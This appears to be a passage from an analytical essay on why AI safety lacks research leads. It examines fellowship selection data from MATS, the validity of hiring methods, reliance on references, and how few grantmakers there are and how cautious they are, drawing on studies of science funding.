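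The companies also employ researchers who work on making AI more capable, a much larger group than their safety teams. Some of them already choose research directions and run teams, and they have skill with large models that safety groups often lack. But they would need time to learn which safety problems matter. yams and colleagues thought there was no substitute for spending a lot of time reasoning about AI safety with others who do the same.

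Some safety leads at companies do more good there than they would elsewhere, so they are not misallocated. Teichman's interviewees distinguished safety research at the companies from the work of building its results into products. A safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders cannot practise this work because it depends on the company's own systems. Someone leading it should probably stay. But no employee, however able, can offer the independence of METR, which refuses money from leading AI companies and their staff so that it can judge their models freely.

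Some people also feel that the field's training programmes send too many people to the companies. One respondent to the summit survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. The respondent did not object to this but wanted more effort to go into experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

### Auditors who do not exist yet

New laws may soon test Painter's prediction, as lawmakers in the United States increasingly want independent organisations to audit AI companies. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November, would go much further by requiring yearly audits and an independent assessment of each company's catastrophic risks roughly every four months.

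Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a demanding system, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions involved or the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called regular auditing very intensive but did not think the difficulty insurmountable. Two members of Congress, assuming there will be a shortage, are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations exist.

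Audits may need people of the same calibre as research leads. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, auditing a company's safety research takes at least one person who could have led it.

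But most auditors would apply standards that others had written, and few would need a research agenda of their own. Many of the posts also depend on bills that may fail. If the strict version passes, demand could jump within a year or two, much faster than anyone can train a lead. Painter expects regulation to draw in company staff at the same time. If auditors quickly fill their senior posts from the companies, misallocation will have been a large part of the problem. If they offer company-level pay and the posts stay empty, a shortage of qualified people will look much more likely.

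### How far to trust employers

Employers know whether their posts are unfilled and whether candidates turn down their offers, but they don't know how the people they rejected would have done. Their reports can therefore be good evidence that a shortage exists but poor evidence of its cause.

Employers also have reason to blame slow growth on a shortage of talent rather than on a clumsy hiring process. MATS, which trains people for the field, described the need for such people in a write-up that ended by asking for donations. Barnes's testimony deserves more weight because she had little to gain by saying that money was not her nonprofit's problem, and saying so risked losing it funding.

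The heads of AI safety organisations know each other, hire from each other and share a few large funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. The fifty-four interviews and the summit memos are not all independent observations, and they may include the same people more than once.

Hiring records would be much more useful than further testimony from employers. No AI safety organisation appears to publish how many research lead posts it has open, how long they stay open or how many candidates decline offers. Suppose two organisations each spent a year failing to hire a lead. The first made offers to six people, who all decided to stay at AI companies. It found people who can do the job, and better terms might bring them in. The second interviewed 40 people and made no offers. Its managers can't tell whether none of the 40 could lead or whether the organisation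 failed to recognise those who could.

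## How hiring loses people who could lead

Fellowships, now the usual way into technical research, have produced better evidence about selection than employers have. In May 2026 a set of unsigned working analyses of MATS's selection data appeared on a separate website. They cover five cohorts of applicants and, for most of those cohorts, include what mentors later thought of the people who got in. The data contain little about who went on to lead a team, but they show how much each stage of selection reveals about a candidate and which candidates it tends to lose.

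### From application to offer

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that a language model read the first forms and removed about a tenth of the applicants. Language models then graded the rest against a rubric, and MATS rejected another 1,187 people based on the scores. Nearly two thirds of the applicants were therefore out before any mentor had looked at them. The remaining 804 applied to individual mentors or small groups of mentors, who invited 519 to a test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of those, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

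Zurek found that many fellowships are even more selective, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants, and noted that reviewers facing thousands of applications have very little time for each. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Either too few applicants could do the work or the programmes set the bar too high, and we can't tell which from admission figures alone.

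These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into the field, because people apply to several programmes. At a 3% acceptance rate, about 2,250 fellowship places in 2026 would mean 75,000 applications. If the typical applicant sent seven, those applications came from about 10,700 people, and roughly one in five got a place. Seven is a guess, although one applicant who kept a record applied to seven.

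That applicant, who writes as yeedrag, described the process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). The seven applications took about 60 hours and led to three offers. The MATS application took 22 of those hours, including a coding test with a perfect score and a research proposal for an interested mentor, and ended in rejection. Astra, a comparable fellowship in Berkeley, reused the same coding score and the same two references, added its own research test, and made an offer. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that accepted about 18% of applicants, at first rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by the rejection and got in touch. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and SPAR reversed the decision, which would have stood if the mentors had not followed up.

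### What each stage can detect

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The standard summary of this research is now Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), which found that earlier summaries had typically overstated validities by 0.10 to 0.20.

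The mistake concerned range restriction. An employer only sees how well the people it hired perform, and they all scored fairly well, so the link between score and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by adjusting validities upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested people who were already in the job and whom the employer had chosen by some other method. Their scores still varied widely, so they needed little or no correction. The revised averages for methods like those in AI safety hiring are:

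| Method | Average validity |
|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 |

Validity varies a lot around these averages. Structured interviews have the highest average, but in about one setting in ten their validity is below 0.18. Combining methods raises validity. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried every combination of five common predictors in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* and found an average validity of 0.47. These figures all come from ordinary jobs, and nobody has comparable ones for leading research.

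MATS's own data suggest that some of its stages do worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a standard coding test over three cohorts. If you picked one applicant who got in and one who didn't, the one who got in had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

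This result understates the test's validity because of range restriction. Suppose a test has a true validity of 0.5 and a programme uses it alone to pick the top 3%. Among those admitted, the correlation would be about 0.2. Anyone who got into MATS with a weak coding score probably had something else in their favour, which lowers the correlation further. The test may still be good at identifying people who can't program, but it gives mentors little information about which strong candidates will do good research. MATS (2026) recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

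Considering everything in the application together predicts performance better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the available information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, equivalent to validities of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so luck inflates these figures somewhat, while range restriction lowers them. Even with the higher validities, MATS calls ranking the best candidates against each other "largely guesswork".

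Mentors' ratings measure how well someone did on a supervised project, which is different from leading one. The closest MATS came to testing for leadership was an exercise in research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the people with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The taste score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the application score, which MATS had already used to screen out 1,187 people. If the same were true of the whole pool, that earlier stage would have removed applicants with excellent taste about as often as applicants with none. Only people who passed that stage took the exercise, so the correlation across all applicants is probably somewhat higher. Nobody has checked whether doing well on the exercise predicts choosing good research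 directions. Even so, a programme that wants future leads would do well to test for taste before it rejects most of its applicants.

### A thousand applicants for thirty places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places and 100 of the applicants could do the job. Assume that ability and scores both follow a bell curve, and that the selection process has a validity of 0.5, slightly better than the average combination in Sackett and colleagues' work.

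The 100 capable people are those more than 1.28 standard deviations above average in ability. The 30 who get in have the highest scores, averaging 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.5, someone's expected ability is half their score, so the typical person admitted is 1.13 standard deviations above average. Actual ability varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. A typical admitted applicant therefore has about a 43% chance of exceeding 1.28, so about 13 of the 30 are capable.

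So 13 capable people get in and 87 don't. Even with a perfect test, 70 of them would have missed out, because there were only 30 places. Selection errors account for the other 17.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 could become research leads, which puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations. By the same calculation, each admitted applicant has a 9% chance of being one of them, so about three of the ten get in. The programme turns away the other seven or so, although it had room for all ten, and gives about 27 places to people who could not become leads.

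| Validity | Capable people admitted, if 100 exist | Capable people admitted, if 10 exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 1 (perfect) | 30 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, leads are rare and selection also misses most of them, though people often treat these as rival views. The rarer the ability, the less a moderately good test helps. The programme would need about 280 places to admit eight of the ten at a validity of 0.5.

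Repeated applications recover some of these losses. If each of the ten had an independent 27% chance at each of seven similar programmes, each would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one. But the chances aren't independent, because programmes look at the same CVs, so someone who looks weak on paper will look weak to all seven. Some programmes, such as MATS and Astra, also share test scores and references.

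Rejected applicants can also try again the following year. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of new ones. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 86 had applied before. Some of them must have been good enough the first time, but others will have improved, and people who have made no progress are less likely to reapply. Similarly, the Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that scientists who first missed out on a grant and later applied again had a higher citation impact than those who succeeded the first time. It attributes this mainly to who chose to reapply. The MATS figures show that a rejection is weak evidence against a person, but they can't show how many rejections were mistakes.

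### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

In the late-2025 interviews, employers told MATS Research that having worked with someone, or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, is better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This suggests a different filter from the narrow credentials that critics often accuse AI safety organisations of hiring on. A candidate with an unremarkable degree and a warm recommendation from a well-known safety researcher may therefore do better than one with a doctorate and no contacts.

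The fellowship data fit this. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI did worst, at 4.4%. Part of the gap exists because people with safety referees tend to have stronger applications in other ways.

Having a safety referee seems to say much less about how people perform once they are in. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Those with a safety referee got an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. Where reviewers' own scores were available, also knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions of the ratings. These results only concern where the referee worked, and what the referee wrote may be more informative. Still, if having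 a safety referee were a good guide to ability, fellows without one should have done noticeably worse.

Relying on references shuts out people whom nobody in the field has worked with. They could get a reference by doing a fellowship, but fellowships are harder to get into without a reference from the field. Still, yeedrag got into one with references from a manager at an insurance company and a professor outside safety research.

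Experienced people from other fields are also at a disadvantage. MATS's application score for empirical research gives half its weight to research skills, then multiplies that half by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Someone with top marks in everything would lose a fifth of the total for having done their research in a distant field. This is sensible for finding people who can start experiments on language models next month, but less so for finding leads, because someone who has run a biology laboratory for ten years has had a lot of practice choosing problems and supervising people, and may need only to learn the subject.

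Distance from the main hubs matters too. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that people who want a technical safety job in the United States should move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Shared offices there and in London give people access to unpublished knowledge and to the researchers whose references carry weight. Kidd accepted that many people can't afford to move. MATS takes remote participants and will pay for them to visit for a week. Haimes, who lives in Colorado, replied that the field had persuaded him to work on its problem and then left him without the support to do it as fully as he could. A reader of Zurek's review similarly complained that researchers outside the United States and Europe can apply to very few of the posts.

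Employers say they are cautious because supervisors are scarce and a bad hire wastes time that nobody can replace. Critics tend to underrate this argument. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of value to an organisation and a bad one removes two. The organisation should then hire only people with at least a two-in-three chance of being good. Among the 1,000 applicants above, 100 of whom could do the job, even the highest scorer has only about a 65% chance, so the organisation would leave the post empty.

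Now suppose a trusted colleague has worked with one candidate for a summer, and the colleague's opinion has a validity of 0.8. If the colleague rates the candidate two standard deviations above average, the chance of a good hire is 70%, and the candidate gets the job. The employer has acted fairly and rationally, but it has turned away 100 capable strangers and hired someone it knew. It also suffers all the harm from a bad hire but almost none of the harm from overlooking a good one, which falls on the rest of the field.

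The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a bad hire does. If a bad hire did only as much harm as a good hire does good, about five of the 1,000 strangers would meet the hiring threshold. Employers rarely explain how they estimate this harm, and a short contract would usually reduce it.

### Hobbhahn's estimate of unused talent

The best-known estimate of how many capable people the field turns away comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every available place. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher one counts people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

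Hobbhahn said he had no solid method. He based his view on the applications Apollo had received so far, the people he had seen training programmes and employers reject, and conversations with others who were hiring. He also said he was biased, since he had just started an organisation himself. His impressions may well have been right, but employers, like other selectors, have difficulty judging applications because some people who look capable on paper aren't.

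Even if the estimate is correct, it concerns contributors, not leads. In the example above, 100 capable people compete for 30 places. That ratio of more than three to one is well within Hobbhahn's range, but only ten of the 100 may be potential leads. Hobbhahn did say that he knew "lots of people" without leadership experience who could run an agenda for three to ten others, but he gave no number. He also suspected that people with both the entrepreneurial and the technical skill to start an organisation were fairly rare.

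Training places have multiplied since 2023. Kidd's first cohort as an organiser had about 30 participants. MATS now takes around 120 at a time, and it announced in 2026 that it runs three cohorts a year instead of two. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Someone who needs half a year of mentoring is therefore more likely to get it than in 2023. But employers now expect AI to take over much of that person's early work, so they probably care less about the upper end of Hobbhahn's range. Nobody seems to have repeated his estimate.

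MATS's figures for mentors are more relevant to the supply of leads. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in its summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He thought at least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, were above MATS's standard of excellence. These are loose figures from a conversation, and the standard is MATS's own. But if they are even roughly right, many more people are willing and able to supervise research than one of the field's largest programmes can use.

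Kidd nevertheless believes that mentorship is the field's main bottleneck. That is consistent with the rejections if most of the rejected mentors already have full-time research jobs, many of them at AI companies, and were offering a few hours a week. The rejections would then be evidence that potential leads are misallocated, more than that selection screens them out. An organisation looking for a full-time lead could learn a lot by asking these mentors what it would take for them to move.

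### Proposed repairs

The employers MATS Research interviewed want to watch candidates for longer before deciding whether to hire them. Some fellowships already allow this. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week programme in London for about 25 people, offers strong projects up to six more months of funding and mentoring, and accepted about 90% of extensions in its last cohort. Because it refuses so few, the extension does little to identify the strongest fellows, but it gives mentors time to see whether a fellow can decide what to do next after the original project ends. Pivotal's figures don't show how often fellows do this.

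Other employers instead proposed four-week work trials, which would let them look at four or five times as many people but produce less research. The example suggests that this could be a good trade. If the programme gave trials to the top 120 applicants instead of full places to the top 30, between five and six of the ten potential leads would get a trial, compared with about three who get full places now. The programme would then only have to recognise half of these potential leads to do as well as the current system. Four weeks may be too short to judge research taste, though, and people with jobs and families can't easily take a month off.

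A third proposal is for mentors to give every fellow a standard evaluation at the end of the program, with separate marks for research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help outsiders most, because employers could compare fellows they don't know. But the marks may not be very independent of each other. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four separate qualities, and a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks for everything. Employers might learn more from asking what the fellow decided without help, and how it turned out, than from another score out of ten.

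Programmes could also tell each other about applicants they narrowly rejected. In the example with 100 capable applicants, 43% of the 30 people admitted are capable, and so are 31% of the next 30. Those next 30 would be much better prospects for another programme than random applicants, of whom 10% are capable. However, they would include only about one lead.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examined rejection letters from 20 organisations and found that many send the same letter to everyone they reject, however close they came. Nearly all advise people to reapply, and almost half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. Applicants who have already taken those courses and keep getting this advice can feel that they aren't making progress. A few programmes do better. ML4Good, a training programme, has seven versions of its letter, and Horizon, which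 places people in policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

Work has begun on a shared database of rejected applicants, which isn't public yet. The post's author isn't sure it would comply with data protection laws. The author also suggests that programmes hand near-misses directly to each other, but doubts they would trust each other's judgement enough. There is some sign that sharing works on a small scale. One reader who had ticked the boxes allowing organisations to pass on an application was invited to apply for other roles. For two or three years, Kidd has sent other programmes the details of mentors MATS couldn't take. A database should probably list only near-misses. If it also recorded who had seemed hopeless, one programme's mistake could prejudice all the others against an applicant, and many people whom one programme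 wrongly rejects now get in elsewhere because another programme assesses them afresh.

Nobody has properly tested any of these proposals, and the closest thing to a test had discouraging results. MATS changed its selection process over four cohorts, including a move towards central review in the last one, and mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. MATS concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does. That may be true, but mentors could also be grading each cohort against its own average, which would hide any real improvement. A better test would admit a few applicants at random from just below the cut-off, without telling mentors which ones they were, and follow them for several years.

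## How grantmakers' capacity and caution limit new leads

Someone whom no employer will hire as a research lead can still become one by winning a grant, but only a few dozen people in the world decide on AI safety grants full-time.

### From proposal to renewal

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, lists three kinds of grant his organisation makes. It funds proposals it receives, renews and expands earlier grants, and creates its own projects and finds people to run them.

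A grantmaker first reads the proposal and either rejects it or investigates, usually by questioning the applicant, looking at past work and talking to people who know the subject. The grantmaker may ask for a different plan, a bigger budget or a shorter grant, and then writes a recommendation for someone more senior, who has less time and knows less about the subject. If that person approves, the new lead gets money for a fixed period and has to ask for more before it runs out.

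In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field is missing, outlines a project to supply it, looks for a founder and helps that person get started.

A would-be lead can drop out at any of these points. If there is no open call, people outside the grantmaker's circle may never learn that money is available. A busy grantmaker may reject an odd proposal after a quick read, or reply so late that the applicant has taken another job. A grantmaker who likes the proposal may fail to persuade the person who approves it. Even a funded lead may get one year of funding for a project that needs three, or lose staff while waiting to hear about a renewal. Active grantmaking lets founders skip the queue, but only if the grantmaker hears about them.

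### Time, standards and risk

Suppose a funder wants every grant to return at least 1.2 times its cost in expected benefit, and it turns down three proposals. The first was excellent, but no grantmaker had the two days needed to find that out. A grantmaker investigated the second thoroughly and concluded that it would do some good but fall short of 1.2. The third had a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth 15 times its cost and would otherwise fail, so its expected return was 1.5. The funder refused it anyway because it didn't want to have to explain a likely failure.

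These refusals look the same to applicants, but hiring more grantmakers would prevent only the first, and lowering the bar would prevent only the second. Preventing the third would take a funder who doesn't mind failing. By the funder's own standards, only the first and third refusals were mistakes.

In practice, limited time and caution overlap. A grantmaker who has spent an hour on a proposal knows less about it than one who has spent a week, and may reasonably ask for a margin of safety, so a lack of time can look like timidity. But a high bar can also go with a willingness to take risks. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes a small programme for research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. It drew more than 100 applications, for between $1,000 and $300,000, and the grantmaker judged about 75% of them not promising. The grantmaker thinks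 middling proposals should usually be rejected too, because most of a portfolio's value comes from a few outliers, and that the proposals worth spending real time on are those that might be either brilliant or a trick.

Funders are also cautious because a grant can do harm, which is a better reason than embarrassment. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn suspected that earlier bets had made funders conservative. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI became one of the main developers of the technology that worried its funder. Hobbhahn thought a small new group was unlikely to repeat this, since in 2023 an organisation with less than about $50 million could hardly train a model near the frontier. That seems right for most research groups, and it suggests that fear of funding another OpenAI is a poor reason to refuse a small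 team.

### How few grantmakers there are

The claim that too few people can assess projects goes back at least to 2019, when Toon Alfrink argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* that the effective altruism community had enough money and people, but too few with the time and knowledge to judge which projects deserved funding. That community supplied much of AI safety's early money and many of its people.

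In 2023, anyone who wanted to start a technical AI safety research group depended heavily on one grantmaker's time. Ajeya Cotra, replying to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and had spent the first few months on researchers who lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Renewals and referrals from existing advisers then took up much of her time. She had put off any open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications, and she applied a higher bar to new organisations than to other grants.

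By the spring of 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, according to a rough estimate a former grantmaker made in about twenty minutes. Including programme leaders and advisers raises the estimate to between 70 and 90. Money grew faster than staff. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funder, compared with about $400 million in published grants the year before. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

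These figures come from a job advertisement, so they are likely to be somewhat high. But they are consistent with each other, since $1 billion divided among 30 to 60 people is between $17 million and $33 million each. Counting all the money a grantmaker moves as additional funding is more doubtful. If colleagues would have approved half of those grants anyway, the new hire adds $15 million.

Having so much money to give out per person discourages small grants most. At $30 million a year and 1,800 working hours, a grantmaker moves about $17,000 an hour. Suppose it takes 30 hours to get to know an untested researcher who wants $100,000 for a first project. In that time the grantmaker could have moved $500,000 elsewhere, perhaps by renewing a grant to an organisation with a known record. Sensible grantmakers don't go purely by dollars per hour, but any who consider it at all will postpone evaluating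 the newcomer. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that legal risk and administrative costs grow with the number of grants, whatever their size. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, while those on Manifund averaged about $26,000.

Funders who are short of time also fall back on people whom someone already trusts. The research nonprofit FAR.AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, limited evaluation capacity meant that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Employers rely on references in much the same way, so a researcher whom nobody in the field knows loses out with both. But FAR.AI relied on nominations because it lacked time to evaluate more people, and more staff could change that.

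Coefficient Giving closed an open call in 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking. The call covered AI governance, so closing it had little direct effect on technical researchers, and the organisation still took general applications in the summer. But the decision shows how staff prioritise when their time is short. Muehlhauser would have liked to keep both going. He chose active grantmaking, even though it takes far more staff time per dollar, because no good applications had come in to fill some important gaps.

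### Why the grantmakers are hard to hire

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking posts in May because it had too few applications. It later told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500 applications. Readers who had applied were annoyed, and one called the process a status game.

Both statements can be true, because Muehlhauser counts only candidates above a high bar for "fit for the role". When a reader asked why a funder with millions unspent didn't hire the runner-up, he replied that it sometimes does, but that people below the bar take up managers' time, which is also scarce. Another reader concluded that he should hire more managers.

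There was some confusion about who qualifies. A former colleague, Julian Hazell, had said that relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years' experience, were harder to find. Muehlhauser replied that his team had hired four people during or just after their studies, and that all four moved a lot of money within 18 months. He thought the limit was how many such people the experienced staff could supervise.

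This is the same dispute as the one about research leads, applied to grantmakers. The four early hires are slight evidence that hiring criteria screen out capable people, since they did the job well without long records. But the organisation picked them from a large field, so their success doesn't show how the 50th-best applicant would have done.

Readers suggested that funders could pay outside experts to review proposals part-time, which is normal in academic funding. Funders could also let many people start by making small grants, then give larger budgets to those who choose well. This would produce a record of newcomers' judgement, which an interview can't, and a poor choice would cost a few thousand dollars instead of a few million.

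### Objections to the bottleneck

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said he could immediately name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million each: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He had occasionally been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or the Fund is wasting its donors' money.

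Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It may be trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, which makes other funders' money more valuable to it. Its extra spending may do good but fall below the funding bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when the grantmaker's staff don't have time to look again. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He also knew of private information that counted against some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices. A reader proposed that he share the information with the Fund.

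Two of the four reasons are a lack of time, one is a high bar, and one results from the concentration of funding in a single source. The reply therefore concedes that some money that could do good is unspent because grantmakers haven't had time to review applications. But all five organisations already exist, and METR reports that a shortage of people limits it more than a shortage of money. Grantmakers could give the five another $50 million with little work, but this might not produce many new leads.

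A second commenter doubted that grantmakers are overworked. Extending Stephen McAleese's headcount gives about 1,400 people in the whole field, including policy, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. If the average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, some of which only need a renewal. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grant.

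A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied in a personal capacity that 1,400 was probably too low, and that renewals can involve weeks of advice on strategy and hiring. The grantmaker's more important objection was that the ratio counts people who already have funding, but the important number is how many more could be working if they got it. The commenter disagreed because nearly anyone could in principle work on AI safety, so this second number has no clear limit. The commenter added that a build-up of unspent money might equally mean that grantmakers should do research themselves.

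Both have a point. A count of existing staff leaves out people who never got a grant, but "people who could be working" is useless until somebody estimates it. For research leads, it may help to consider how many each grantmaker would need to find. Suppose half of the 50 work on technical research and each finds one new lead a year. That would add 25 leads a year to a field of a thousand technical researchers, which needs roughly 90 to 170. Supply would grow by at least 15% a year, without waiting for anyone to finish an apprenticeship. Adding grantmakers could therefore be well worthwhile even if the current ones look underworked when measured by staff per grantmaker, provided each can find one lead a year.

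Other readers asked why the funder didn't lower the bar, which could mean deciding on less evidence or accepting a lower expected return. Coefficient Giving's staff spend a lot of time forming their own detailed view of each grant. Deciding on less evidence would save some of that time, but they would wrongly fund and wrongly reject more projects. One reader had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. Accepting a lower return would save little time and would give money to projects that the grantmaker thinks are worse. Deciding on less evidence would help a would-be lead with an unusual record more if the funder stopped requiring evidence that only insiders have, such as a reference from a known researcher.

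How far a lower bar would help depends on who is just below it. The Long-Term Future Fund provides some earlier evidence. Bergal (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Fund's applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, the Fund raised its bar because less money was available, not because applicants had become worse. By its own ratings, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

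That 28% is also an existing group of marginal grantees. Comparing their later careers with those of the other 72% would take little effort and would test the thin-supply explanation fairly directly. The Fund doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

In 2023, another manager at the Fund thought that grantmaking capacity and a lack of good applications had once been its main limits, but that it was now limited mainly by a lack of money and strategic vision. He was unsure how hard Open Philanthropy was trying to hire grantmakers, since people there who could have done the job had moved on to other projects. The main constraint on AI safety funding has evidently changed more than once in a few years, so a report from 2023 or even early 2026 may not stay accurate for long.

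### Founders as the other bottleneck

In a footnote, Muehlhauser concedes that active grantmaking is also short of founders. He argues that grantmakers can find more founders by searching longer, and that much of Coefficient Giving's success has come from people outside its immediate networks who went on to build large new organisations.

If he is right, this is good evidence against thin supply, because people who could found something important already existed and grantmakers had not found them through ordinary applications. Most had probably never applied, since grantmakers had to go looking for them, and that fits misallocation better than filtering.

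But Muehlhauser doesn't state how many founders his team approached, how many accepted, or how many of the projects did well. His examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised auditors. Some of these need a research lead and others mainly need a good organiser.

One commenter described four situations, in which strong applicants and money are each either plentiful or scarce, and thought that AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants. In that situation, hiring more grantmakers is worthwhile only if active grantmaking works, and the commenter expected it to be hard because most attempts to build up a field are. Whether it works seems to be the main question, because screening applications cannot create a lead, and a second screener adds little if the good applicants are already funded. But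 a grantmaker who can persuade one professor or company researcher a year to start a safety group is worth far more than their salary. Coefficient Giving could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its searches succeed.

### What studies of science funding show about caution

AI safety funders publish little about the proposals they refuse, so the best evidence on reviewers' caution comes from medicine and biology.

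*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real competition for medical research grants. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. The study measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject terms had never appeared together in the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

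Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals went to stricter reviewers. It doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because the experiment measured scores, not what the research later achieved, and highly novel proposals may fail more often. The reviewers were specialists marking anonymous text, whereas AI safety grantmakers are often generalists who know the applicant's name and can ask questions. Grantmakers might be less biased against novelty, because their job includes looking for gaps, or more biased, because a generalist who can't follow an unusual argument has to trust somebody else's opinion of it.

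In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) tested whether reviewers' scores predicted the output of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited publications and 14% fewer later patents. These figures control for the applicant's previous publications, grants and institution, so the scores contained information that a CV would not have revealed.

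This supports paying people to read proposals carefully, since a lottery among plausible CVs would discard that information. But the decline is gradual. If applicants just below an AI safety funder's bar were one standard deviation worse than the average grantee and the same relationship held, their work would attract about 85% as many citations. A funder with unspent money at the end of the year should accept that.

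The relationship may not hold for AI safety leads. Li and Agha had data only on funded grants, so their figure for applicants below the funding cutoff is an extrapolation. Most of the applicants had long records and a laboratory, which first-time leads lack. Citations are also a poor measure of whether safety research reduces any danger. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data and found that among grants ranked in the top fifth, scores predicted productivity poorly. So reviewers can probably tell good proposals from bad ones much better than they can rank the good ones. The fellowship data from MATS showed a similar pattern.

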